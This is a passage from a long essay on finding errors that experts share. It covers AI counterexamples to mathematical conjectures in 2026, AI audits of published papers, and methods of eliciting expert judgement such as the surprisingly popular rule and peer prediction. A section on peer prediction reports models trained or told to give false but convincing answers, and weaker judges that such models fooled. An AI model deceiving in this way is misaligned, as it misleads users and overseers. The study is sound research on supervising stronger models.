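Mathematics is the easiest place to search, because a false theorem often has a counterexample, a specific case that meets the theorem's conditions but not its conclusion. For example, 9 is a counterexample to the claim that every odd number above 1 is prime. People can check a counterexample without having to trust the person or model that found it. Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, used AI to check a few dozen papers in his own areas. It flagged mistakes in five, and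 all five were real. He writes that he can verify a counterexample to a lemma in a few minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

A counterexample can also expose a mistake that both an expert and a model have accepted. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, describes having two AI models write an exposition of a theory he needed. He read it through and then passed it to a company that was building a tool for computer-checked proofs. The company reported an explicit counterexample to one of the claims. The models had described a standard construction wrongly, and Buzzard had missed the error.

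### Counterexamples to recent theorems

MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics, published a larger search in October 2026. Dekoninck, Gehrunger and three colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from papers on arXiv, an online archive that does not referee submissions, and look for explicit counterexamples. A verification step and a severity rating followed. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Gehrunger, 2026) gives the results.

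| Class | Meaning | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge | The intent is clear, but the literal statement has a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor | An error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major | A central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

Gehrunger writes that the model "reported" major errors in about 6% of the earlier papers. The figure is therefore the share of papers with flags that survived a check, and the papers' authors may not accept all of those flags.

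The rate also depends on how researchers define severity. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which introduces a family of open models, includes a benchmark of 717 known issues in mathematics preprints, mostly drawn from corrections in later versions. It counts an issue as serious if fixing it would require an essentially new proof or giving up much of the result, even when that result is only a supporting lemma. MathArena examined only main results, so it could leave out a broken lemma that *K2-Horizon* would count as serious.

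The share of papers with major errors fell by three quarters between the two periods, but only two papers in the later period had them. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because at the earlier rate a sample of 137 papers would contain two or fewer with major errors only about 1% of the time. The share of papers with any counterexample fell from 64% to 39%, which is stronger evidence of a change because it is based on many more papers.

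Gehrunger thinks the likely explanation is that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. More than a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged AI use in the later period. He also suggests that some recent papers are partly AI-generated, and that models may have more trouble finding errors in AI-generated arguments. The papers have improved if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, many mistakes remain and the checker misses them because it is prone to the same ones.

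The pattern slightly favours the first explanation. Major findings fell by 75%, minor ones by 47% and edge cases by 22%. An author who runs a check will usually fix a serious error but may ignore a pedantic one. A checker that overlooks AI-written mistakes has no obvious reason to overlook the serious ones most. However, acknowledged AI use is too rare to explain the whole drop. If a quarter of the papers had become flawless and the rest had stayed the same, the share with any counterexample would have fallen only to about 48%. More authors probably used AI than acknowledged it, though the two samples may also differ in their mix of subjects. Running a checker from an unrelated company on the same papers could help distinguish between the two explanations.

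### When a counterexample misses the point

More than a quarter of the earlier papers fell into the edge class. A counterexample in this class refutes the statement as written without contradicting anything its author believes.

In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem with conjectures, which are statements that mathematicians propose without a proof. They gave OpenAI models a random sample of 200 conjectures from recent preprints. There were up to three rounds, and only unresolved conjectures went on to the next. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. The median cost of an attempt ranged from about $0.41 in the cheapest round to $1.71 in the most expensive.

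Some of the counterexamples were very simple. One, offered against a conjecture in number theory, was the trivial group, which has a single element. Another was a graph with one vertex. The models' answers often included a statement that the conjecture was refuted "exactly as stated" and a list of amendments that would rescue it. The people who posed the conjectures had probably meant to exclude such cases and forgotten to say so.

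About 60% of the counterexamples that passed review in the first two rounds were "off-the-shelf", meaning that they would be on a specialist's standard list of things to try. A model made this classification, and each counterexample was reviewed by a fresh copy of the model that had proposed it. Jenne and colleagues did not attempt expert verification, so the 70 are unconfirmed. An auditor looking for false beliefs can add the obvious exclusions to a refuted statement and run the search again. If the new version also fails, it is more likely that the author held a false belief.

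### Three beliefs that AI overturned in 2026

Most of the conjectures in that sample belong to one or two authors. In 2026, AI also refuted several conjectures that whole fields had worked on for decades.

**The unit distance conjecture.** In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a well-chosen square grid, the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. Nobody had beaten the grid by much in 80 years, which was a good reason to expect he was right. But the best proven upper limit, from 1984, was about n^(4/3), so a much better arrangement had not been ruled out.

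On 20 May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, using a theorem in number theory from the 1960s. Buzzard recounts that other people at first had to rely on the word of mathematicians who had seen the argument early and checked it. OpenAI had reason to collect their statements. Seven months earlier, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, one of its executives had announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, but the solutions were already in the literature.

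Six days after the announcement, the company Logical Intelligence had translated the paper into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Its version assumed the theorem from the 1960s without proving it. On 26 June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete version that assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. The model that wrote it produced 1.2 million lines of code in three weeks.

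The **Jacobian conjecture** dates from 1939 and concerns maps that take several numbers and return equally many, each calculated by a polynomial. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map can be undone in a small region around any point. The conjecture is that a single polynomial map then undoes it everywhere.

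Specialists disagreed about whether the Jacobian conjecture was true. In 1997 Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the problem for years, titled an article *To Believe or Not to Believe: The Jacobian Conjecture*. Many announced proofs had failed, but those failures did not show that the conjecture was false. In July 2026 an AI-generated counterexample in three dimensions disproved the conjecture for three or more dimensions, leaving the two-dimensional case open. The headline of Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes it as the "biggest conjecture" in which AI had yet played a role. The counterexample is much easier to check than the one for unit distances. The reader calculates the determinant, confirms that it is constant, and substitutes two different points that give the same output, which shows that the map cannot be undone.

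Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. Around 1960 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could do fundamentally better, but a student, Anatoly Karatsuba, soon found one that did. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured a new limit of about n log n steps, which David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached in 2019. Harvey wrote in an October 2026 note that this was widely believed to be the best possible, although nobody had proved it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that needs very slightly fewer steps, as Scott Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse*.

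The algorithm serves as the counterexample, but running it a few times cannot refute the old belief, which is about how the number of steps grows as the numbers become arbitrarily long. Refuting it requires a proof that the algorithm takes fewer than n log n steps for all sufficiently long numbers.

### Open conjectures and errors recorded as fact

All three beliefs were false, but the experts had labelled them as unproved, and many had searched for counterexamples as well as proofs. This makes them different from beliefs that nobody thinks to question. In a discussion of Buzzard's post, one mathematician describes spending weeks trying both to prove and to disprove the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, which was also disproved in 2026.

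Some old questions had also received less attention than their age suggests. On 11 July 2026, Buzzard learned that an OpenAI model had found a counterexample in algebraic geometry that answered a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. Buzzard had once worked hard on the question for a week. An Anthropic model translated the counterexample into 1,076 lines of Lean within four hours, and Buzzard needed less than five minutes to confirm that the code stated the result correctly and that the proof passed. A colleague remarked that such an easy counterexample only showed that people had not thought about the problem enough.

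An open conjecture becomes an error in an answer key when someone records it as an established result. Suppose a question writer in 2025 asked how fast the best possible multiplication algorithm is and recorded "n log n" as the answer. A model that had read the same textbooks as the writer would probably have agreed, and both would have been wrong to treat the answer as settled, because no one had proved the lower bound. The specialists who wrote those textbooks knew this and might well have objected to the question.

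Other errors are recorded as plain facts. Nature's *AI agents sniff out decades-old errors in scientific literature* (August 2026) reports that AI audits had found mistakes ranging from typos to incorrect boiling points. Cheng (2026) describes one of these cases in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. A chemist named Pios was using a model to predict boiling points when he found that its results clearly conflicted with a 75-year-old database. He assumed his model was wrong, but then checked the original publications and found that the error was in the database.

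That boiling point was a value someone had recorded once, not a conjecture, and later researchers had no particular reason to measure it again. Such entries are more promising targets in a search for shared errors, because researchers are not already looking for the mistake. They are also harder to find, since nothing marks them as doubtful. Pios's model helped because it calculated a value from other data instead of repeating a memorised one.

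### Methodological errors in clinical research

A single counterexample seldom refutes an empirical claim. For example, a drug can help most patients even if one does not recover. Reviewers therefore look for errors in how researchers reached their conclusion, such as a faulty procedure for assigning patients to groups.

In a preprint of October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California compared 15 models with human reviewers at this task. The study extended a well-known experiment from 2008. *Keep calm and carry on* describes how researchers in that experiment added nine major and five minor errors to each of three clinical trial papers that a journal had accepted. More than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, found on average between 2.6 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in a paper.

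Rust and his colleagues gave the models the same manuscripts. The models found between 53% and 96% of the errors, against about 27% for people, according to Geekweek Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 performed best. Since the models' training data might have included information about the 2008 experiment, the researchers prepared a second set from randomised trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error. Opus 5.5 found 99% of the errors in that set. Models took between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes per review on average, according to Gomenyuk's *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (2026).

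Two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, marked the reviews against a fixed answer key without knowing who wrote each review. The winner was also an Anthropic model, but this probably matters little because matching a review to a list of known errors is fairly easy. A bigger limitation is that the key contains only the errors the researchers inserted. The score therefore measures recall, and a reviewer could score 99% while also raising many false alarms.

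The comparison with people is not entirely fair either. The reviewers in 2008 did not know the papers contained deliberate errors, and a busy reviewer who has found two reasons to reject a paper may not look for a third. Even so, the gap is very large, and a journal that wants to catch known kinds of error has good reason to use a model.

The study is less informative about shared errors because its list of 14 types, like TruthfulQA's list of misconceptions, covers only mistakes that somebody has already recognised. Planted errors can also be easier or harder to see than natural ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), all seven planted errors that every tested system missed in psychology papers were deletions.

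### An audit of published AI papers

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, searched for natural errors instead. They drew 2,500 papers at random from three leading AI venues and had OpenAI's GPT-5 check each one, for less than $0.50 per paper. They counted only "objective" mistakes, such as wrong formulas, invalid steps in proofs, miscalculations, and text that contradicts a table. They did not assess novelty, writing quality or experimental design.

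One copy of GPT-5 listed possible mistakes, and a second removed those it classified as false alarms. The second also marked mistakes as potentially substantive if they might change some of the results, alter how a reader interprets them or cause real confusion. This two-step checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. Of the flagged mistakes, 54% were in mathematics and formulas. The average per paper for NeurIPS, a large annual conference, rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Bianchi and colleagues also found an increase when they gave the checker only the first ten pages of each paper.

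To validate the flags, the researchers read 60 papers in which the checker had found at least one potentially substantive mistake. They confirmed 263 of its 316 flags in these papers, a precision of 83%. If the same precision holds for all 2,500 papers, the average is about 3.9 real mistakes per paper. This estimate may be slightly off because the 60 papers were not a random sample of the whole. The researchers who judged the flags had also built the checker, and they had seen its reasoning.

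Many of the false alarms came from the software that converted each page to plain text. In one case it dropped a square root sign, turning a correct rate of 1/√n into 1/n, which the checker flagged as an error. A person can easily dismiss mistakes like this, but specialist claims are harder to judge. In a dispute over 872 supposed major errors in astrophysics, for example, Durrett (2026) replied in *In defense of astrophysics* that many were errors by the AI.

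The checker found 60% of the 90 mistakes that the researchers inserted into copies of their own papers, so the figure of 3.9 real mistakes per paper is probably too low, though most are minor. People judged 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes to be substantive. The checker judged 76 to be substantive, including 62 of those 86.

A model's memory can help it find errors. In one confirmed case, a model with no search tool flagged a paper's statement that a dataset contained 30 million pairs of phrases. The real number was about 0.3 million, which the model must have learned in training.

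### A flawed argument and a false conclusion

When an audit finds a flaw in an argument, the conclusion may still be true. Three of the mistakes Bianchi and colleagues describe lead to different verdicts on the claims involved.

A theorem in a 2021 paper stated that a type of neural network always gives different representations to different graphs. The checker found an unjustified step in the proof. A human reviewer then built two graphs, each with two unconnected nodes. The nodes carry the numbers 0 and 2 in the first graph and 1 and 3 in the second. The reviewer chose a network layer that swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. The representation pools the numbers from before and after the swap, so both graphs end up with 0, 1, 2 and 3. This counterexample proved the theorem false, which the unjustified step alone did not.

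A proof in a 2024 paper treated the size of a sum as equal to the sum of the sizes, when it can be smaller. The checker suggested replacing the equals sign with "less than or equal to" and adding a missing absolute value. The proof works with these two corrections, and the theorem itself was true.

The third case falls in between. A 2022 paper moved a logarithm inside an integral, which is not generally valid, to derive the quantity that its method is designed to maximise. The method loses its justification but may still work well, because whether a system learns from a few examples is an experimental question.

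Authors often do not know whether a theorem is still true after an error is found in its proof. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) collects 100 mathematics papers from arXiv whose authors later corrected an error. One of these errors leaves the main results unchanged, but another affects the main result, of which the authors write, "we do not know whether it is true". Castillo-Ramirez was less uncertain after a model checked one of his own papers from 2023. The proof of one theorem was wrong, as his co-author had already noticed, but he thinks the theorem still holds, which was also the model's assessment.

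A calculation shows how much a flawed proof should lower confidence in a theorem. Let q be the share of published theorems that are false, and f the share of true theorems whose published proof has a flaw. Every proof of a false theorem has a flaw somewhere, so the chance that a theorem is false, given that its proof is flawed, is

q / (q + (1 − q)f).

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 theorems are false, and that a fifth of the 980 true ones have flawed proofs. The false theorems' proofs must also be flawed, so there are 216 flawed proofs, of which 20 (9%) belong to false theorems. In a more careful field, where only 5% of true theorems have flawed proofs, the total falls to 69 and the share rises to 29%. In both fields, a flawed proof is a good reason to look for a counterexample, but most theorems with flawed proofs are true. These percentages assume that the auditor finds all flaws equally easily.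 If flaws in proofs of false theorems are easier to find, then a theorem is more likely to be false when the auditor finds a flaw in its proof.

The same distinction applies in medicine. If the investigators in a trial could predict which patient would get the drug, they may have given it to healthier people, so the trial is weak evidence that the drug works. But the drug may still work, and better trials may already have shown that it does. Gomenyuk points out that an error in a paper does not necessarily mean the underlying study was badly wrong. Some errors in trial reports are failures to describe something the researchers may have done properly.

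Failed attempts to reproduce a result need similar care. Cheng describes an audit in which AI agents tried to reproduce the claims of papers from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference. Of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, the agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in only 34. The reasons included missing files and outdated software, and four papers depended on models that were no longer available. These problems don't show that a claim is false. In one case, though, the auditors could compare a claim directly with what it described. The paper advertised that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%.

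Most scientific claims do not come with a released file that anyone can inspect. To show that one is false, researchers usually need new data, such as a larger trial or another measurement, or at least a forecast of whether the finding would replicate. Until then, an evaluator who finds a flawed argument behind an item in an answer key can record that the answer has lost its support. Replacing it with the opposite answer could introduce an error into the key, because the original answer may still be true.

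## Asking experts where their own field is wrong

An ordinary poll of specialists won't reveal a textbook error that only a minority of them know about, because it counts every opinion once and returns the most common one. If two specialists in 50 know about an error, the poll will show 96% support for the false claim.

A majority vote can even be less accurate than its average voter. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Prelec, Seung and McCoy asked art professionals, mostly gallery managers, whether various 20th-century artworks were worth more than $30,000. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of answering correctly, but the majority was right only 10% of the time. All the professionals knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote in effect counted this fact once per person, so it outweighed the clues that some of them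 had noticed in the work itself.

### Questions that get past the consensus

Interviewers can learn more by asking experts about their disagreements. Three questions are useful:

- **What do most of your colleagues believe that you think is false?** An expert asked for "the answer" may report the standard view out of caution or politeness. This question makes it clear that the interviewer already knows the standard view.
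- **What evidence would change your mind?** A specific reply gives the evaluators something to look for, and sometimes the evidence already exists in a neighbouring field. An expert who cannot think of any such evidence may be repeating something they never examined.
- **What do textbooks still repeat that specialists no longer believe?** This is probably the cheapest way to find errors, because the specialists have already done the work. For example, many textbooks printed a map of the tongue with separate regions for sweet, salty, sour and bitter long after taste researchers knew it was wrong.

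Interviewers should ask these questions in private, since an expert may not want to criticise a senior colleague's best-known result in public. Each reply identifies a possible error that still needs adjudication.

### Structured elicitation

Structured elicitation is a set of procedures for collecting expert judgements while limiting the influence of status and group pressure. Researchers could use it to search for shared errors in four steps.

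1. **Choose experts who are likely to disagree.** Members of one school learned from the same teachers and papers, so ten of them may add little to the first. Rival schools have a motive to look for each other's mistakes, and people in adjacent fields see different evidence. Robin Warren, who first noticed the bacteria in patients' stomachs that turned out to cause most ulcers, was a pathologist, not a stomach specialist.
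2. **Take private estimates.** Each expert writes down a probability and the reasons for it before hearing from anyone else. If a famous professor speaks first, the others may adjust their answers, and the evaluators cannot recover what they would have said.
3. **Share the reasons.** The experts read or discuss each other's arguments, preferably without names attached.
4. **Take revised estimates, again in private.** The evaluators keep both rounds. If an expert drops an objection after seeing new evidence, that is informative. If the expert drops it without giving a reason, the objection may still be worth checking.

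Three established methods use parts of this procedure.

| | Delphi | IDEA | Cooke's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | Two or more, in writing | Two, with a discussion in between | Usually one |
| What experts see from others | An anonymous summary of answers and reasons | Other experts' estimates and reasons | Usually nothing |
| Final answer | The group's median or consensus | Usually a plain average | An average weighted by test performance |
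| Risk in a search for shared errors | Dissenters give way | The average hides the dissenter | The test rewards conventional knowledge |

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed Delphi in the 1950s. IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", and its discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings rather than produce agreement. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of IDEA on questions about managing natural resources. Pooled estimates almost always beat individual ones. Estimates improved further in the second round, partly because the experts had cleared up ambiguous wording.

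Pooling experts' answers helps estimate a quantity, but it can hide a shared error. Suppose that in 1985 twelve doctors had estimated the probability that bacteria cause most ulcers. If eleven said 5% and one said 95%, the average would be 12.5%, which looks like mild doubt about the majority view. Evaluators looking for errors should read the individual answers and ask the doctor who said 95% for evidence.

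Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who perform well on test questions whose answers the organisers know. For each quantity, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. On 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert would average one true value below the range, nine in its lower part, nine in its upper part and one above it. Suppose an overconfident expert has five in each. Cooke uses a statistical test to calculate the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do this badly, which here is about 1 in 7,000. He multiplies this probability by a score that is higher for narrower ranges, and gives no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a threshold. The overconfident expert would therefore have almost no influence.

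Weighting experts by their scores on test questions can help a dissenter with a good record outweigh more prominent colleagues. But the test questions need accepted answers, so they measure how well someone knows the settled parts of the field. An expert can do well on them and still hold the field's misconceptions. If one of the accepted answers is a shared error, an expert who knows better will lose marks for answering correctly.

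### The surprisingly popular rule

Prelec and colleagues proposed a way to find a well-informed minority without any test questions. The rule has three steps:

1. Ask each person for an answer.
2. Ask each person what percentage of the others will give each answer.
3. Choose the answer that is more common than people predicted on average.

Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% say yes, but on average they expect 75% to say yes. "No" then gets 35% of the vote, more than the predicted 25%, so the rule chooses "no", which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg.

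The predictions help because the two groups know different things. People who say yes usually know only that Philadelphia is a large, famous city, so they expect nearly everyone to agree with them. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg also realise that many others will guess Philadelphia. Both groups therefore predict a high vote for yes, but the people who know the right answer vote no, so the actual vote for yes is lower than predicted.

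Prelec and colleagues also showed that no method based only on votes and confidence can work in every case. They built models of two questions, one about Philadelphia and one about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is).

| | Philadelphia (right answer: no) | Columbia (right answer: yes) |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters in their answer | 67% | 67% |
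| Confidence of no voters in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Yes vote that yes voters predict | 86% | 50% |
| Yes vote that no voters predict | 71% | 25% |
| Average predicted yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The first three rows are identical, so nobody could use them to tell which question has the answer "yes". Only the predictions differ.

The proof that the rule works for two-answer questions is short. Let a be the share of people who vote for the right answer, and b the share who would have voted for it if it had been wrong. People have some evidence about the truth, so a is larger than b. Someone who gives the right answer a probability c of being right will predict that it gets a share of

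ca + (1 − c)b.

This is a weighted average of a and b, so it equals a if the person is certain and is below a otherwise. The average prediction for the right answer is therefore below its actual share of the vote, even if that share is small.

The theorem assumes that:

- the panel is infinitely large, and not everyone votes for the right answer
- everyone has the same background knowledge and knows how people would vote in either case
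- once the truth is fixed, each person's private evidence is independent of everyone else's
- people update their beliefs correctly, vote for the answer they find more likely and report honestly.

Real people don't meet these conditions, but the rule tolerates some departures. If people find the prediction too hard and write 50%, for example, the result moves closer to a majority vote.

### How much the rule gained

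Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, and it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals and 14% for general knowledge. On the 290 items for which people also gave their confidence, the rule made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

The choice of questions probably improved the rule's results. Each question about a capital named the state's largest city, which is often not the capital. The researchers also picked the general-knowledge questions so that the majority had been wrong on about half of them in earlier trials. Most answer keys have a much smaller share of errors, so the rule would have fewer wrong majorities to correct and more chances to overturn a correct one.

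The rule has done less well in forecasting. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, compared the rule's predictions about sports and elections with those of a majority vote.

| Forecasts | Forecasters | Majority right | Surprisingly popular answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
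| 216 football games | Students with the best scores on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 110 US election races | All participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| 110 US election races | People with the best scores on a politics quiz | 79.5% | 82.7% |
| 110 US election races | People who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable" | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly well-informed fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

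The gains among people who did well on the quizzes are small, at two and a half football games (ties count as half) and three and a half election races. They fit the theory that the rule needs an informed minority, but they could also be chance. Relative to the majority, the rule did worst among people who rated themselves as experts, which is a good reason to test expertise instead of asking people to rate their own.

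### When there is no informed minority

The rule cannot find an error if nobody on the panel has evidence against it. Suppose that in 1975 all doctors believed stress and acid caused most ulcers, but 3% ticked "bacteria" by accident. If the doctors had predicted that 1% would choose bacteria, the rule would have picked bacteria, but it would have been right by luck, because the doctors had only underestimated the number of accidental ticks. If they had predicted 5%, it would have picked stress and acid.

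A misinformed minority can also make the rule pick a wrong answer. If 6% of people believe that the Moon landings were faked and the public expects only 3% to believe it, "faked" is surprisingly popular. The theorem rules this out by assuming that people know how common each opinion would be under each possible answer, but people often don't know this. Evaluators should therefore treat a surprisingly popular answer as a reason to recheck the answer key, not as a correction to it.

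Language models seem to be poor panels for this method. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models yes-or-no questions from four collections and collected 25 answers per model at each setting. Neither this rule nor any other way of combining the answers gave a consistent gain. The models were much better at predicting other models' answers than at judging whether an answer was right.

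On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. The individual models were right on only 10–28% of these questions, though, so reversing almost any of their answers would have scored well. Some of their "mistakes" may also have been errors in the answer key, since other audits found many in that exam.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, offer a theoretical reason for such results. In their model of a panel of AI systems, a majority vote favours the right answer at least as strongly on average as the surprisingly popular rule does. They attribute this to capable models having less of the systematic bias that the rule corrects in people. That may hold for typical questions, but a search for shared errors targets the questions where the bias remains. To correct it, the rule would need an informed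 minority among the models, and models trained on similar text may not include one.

### Bayesian truth serum

A respondent can manipulate the surprisingly popular rule by giving a dishonestly low prediction for a favoured answer. Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, which he published in 2004, discourages this by scoring both the answer and the prediction. If x is the share of people who gave a respondent's answer and y is the average share that people predicted for it, the answer earns

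ln(x / y).

In the Philadelphia example, people who answered "no" earn ln(35/25), or about 0.34, and those who answered "yes" earn ln(65/75), or about −0.14. (Strictly, the method uses a geometric average of the predictions.) The second part of the score penalises inaccurate predictions. Someone who correctly predicted 65% loses nothing, while someone who predicted 90% loses about 0.23.

Respondents can expect to score best by answering honestly because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who doubts a textbook claim will usually think that such doubts are more common than other people suppose, so they expect doubt to be surprisingly popular and can expect the best score by admitting to it. This requires the other respondents to be honest too and the panel to be large.

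This method could help with experts who keep unpopular views to themselves. In 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used it in a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices. Psychologists who had an incentive to tell the truth admitted to more of them. But the method rewards honest reports equally whether the belief is true or false, so it can only bring out doubts that respondents already have.

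Bayesian truth serum may be more useful with language models for estimating confidence than for choosing answers. In Shuo Liu's *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* (2026), four models judged 871 code-review items. Every version of the method was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote, but its confidence estimates were closer to its actual accuracy.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction also rewards people for how their reports relate to other people's, but it doesn't have to ask them for predictions. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) gives the example of academic reviewers who all believe that 20% of submitted papers are good. Suppose a reviewer likes 70% of good papers and 20% of bad ones. A reviewer who likes a paper should then expect a 43% chance that a second reviewer likes it, compared with 24% for a reviewer who dislikes it.

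If the journal paid reviewers for agreeing, a reviewer who liked the paper would expect to earn more by rejecting it, since the second reviewer will probably reject it. Peer prediction instead treats "accept" as a forecast that the second reviewer has a 43% chance of accepting, and "reject" as a forecast of 24%. It then pays according to how well the forecast fits the second reviewer's report. A reviewer who liked the paper believes the chance is 43%, so they expect to earn more by reporting "accept".

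According to *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016), the original method requires the organisers to know the beliefs that everyone starts from (here, the 20% and the reviewers' habits), and participants can often earn more by coordinating on uninformative reports than by being honest. Later methods fix some of this, but in a large class of them participants can never earn more by being honest than by all agreeing to swap the labels, saying "reject" for "accept" and the reverse. Consistency checks cannot detect swapped labels either.

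### Evaluating language models by peer prediction

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to evaluate models that are too strong for the available judges. Their method needs no answer key. Several models answer the same question, and a separate, often much smaller model acts as the predictor. To score model A's answer, the predictor estimates the probability of model B's answer twice, first without seeing A's answer and then with it. A earns

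log P(B's answer, given A's answer) − log P(B's answer).

If A's answer raises the predictor's estimate from 10% to 20%, A gains log 2, or about 0.69, and if it lowers the estimate from 10% to 5%, A loses the same amount. The models take turns in each role, and A's score combines the results for all the other models. The idea is that an honest, informative answer helps the predictor anticipate what others will say, while a lie usually doesn't.

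Qiu and colleagues proved that honest answers form an equilibrium, meaning that no model can expect to gain by lying if all the others are honest. "Honest" here means that a model reports its own belief, which may be false. No other equilibrium gives the models a higher reward. The proof assumes that all models start from the same beliefs, while a second theorem instead assumes a large and varied group of models.

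In one experiment, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to deceive, then retrained it using peer prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the predictor had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest models from ones told to give false but convincing answers. Judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked better as the size gap grew, even when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the size of the predictor. They suggest that a weak predictor can't solve the problem itself and so relies more on the answer it is given, which means a misleading answer makes its prediction worse and gets a lower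 score.

The method is less reliable on single questions. In tests that paired an honest copy of a model with a deceptive copy, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the pair, compared with 50% expected by chance. Scores are therefore more useful for comparing models over many questions than for deciding whether one answer is true.

Results also depended on how many models were deceptive. With four copies of one model and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones once they made up at least half of the group. A smaller, 360-million-parameter predictor was less prone to favoring deceptive models, though its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

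Qiu and colleagues did not report a test in which honest models all share a false belief, but the formula suggests that the method would not expose it. Suppose every model but one answers that stress and acid cause most ulcers, and the predictor initially gives this answer a probability of 70%. A model whose answer raises that probability to 95% earns 0.31. The one model that is right loses 0.34 if its answer, "bacteria", lowers the probability to 50%. It could do better by also explaining why the others would go wrong, since this would help the predictor. But if all the models are wrong, none can supply such an explanation.

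The results by subject are consistent with this concern. Peer prediction scores correlated with accuracy at about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, but close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Popular misconceptions may be one reason for the negative correlation, but Qiu and colleagues did not test this.

### Adversarial collaboration

Scoring rules can reveal a disagreement, but they cannot settle it. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a test together. They write down what each side's theory predicts and which results would count against it, preferably with a neutral arbiter. Then they run the test and publish the results jointly. Agreeing in advance makes it harder for the losing side to complain that the test was unfair.

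A dispute over money and happiness shows how this can correct a popular claim. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising at an income of about $75,000. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising. He and Kahneman then worked together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. They suspected that happiness levelled off only among unhappy people, tested this on Killingsworth's data, and reported in 2023 that the levelling-off was limited to roughly the least happy fifth. The 2010 questions had distinguished degrees of unhappiness better than degrees of happiness.

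Some collaborations leave the dispute unresolved. Supporters of two theories of consciousness agreed on a set of predictions, which independent laboratories tested on 256 people. The results, published in *Nature* in 2025, contradicted important predictions of both theories, but neither camp gave up its theory. The findings were still useful to anyone writing an answer key, because they showed that neither theory should be listed as established fact.

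When an expert disputes an item, evaluators can have the expert and the item's author agree in advance on a calculation, measurement or archival record that would settle the dispute, and on what each result would mean. This only works if someone is willing to argue against the accepted answer. For forecasts, people who disagree can similarly bet against each other in a prediction market, where the outcome of a later event settles the bets.

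### How much weight to give dissenters

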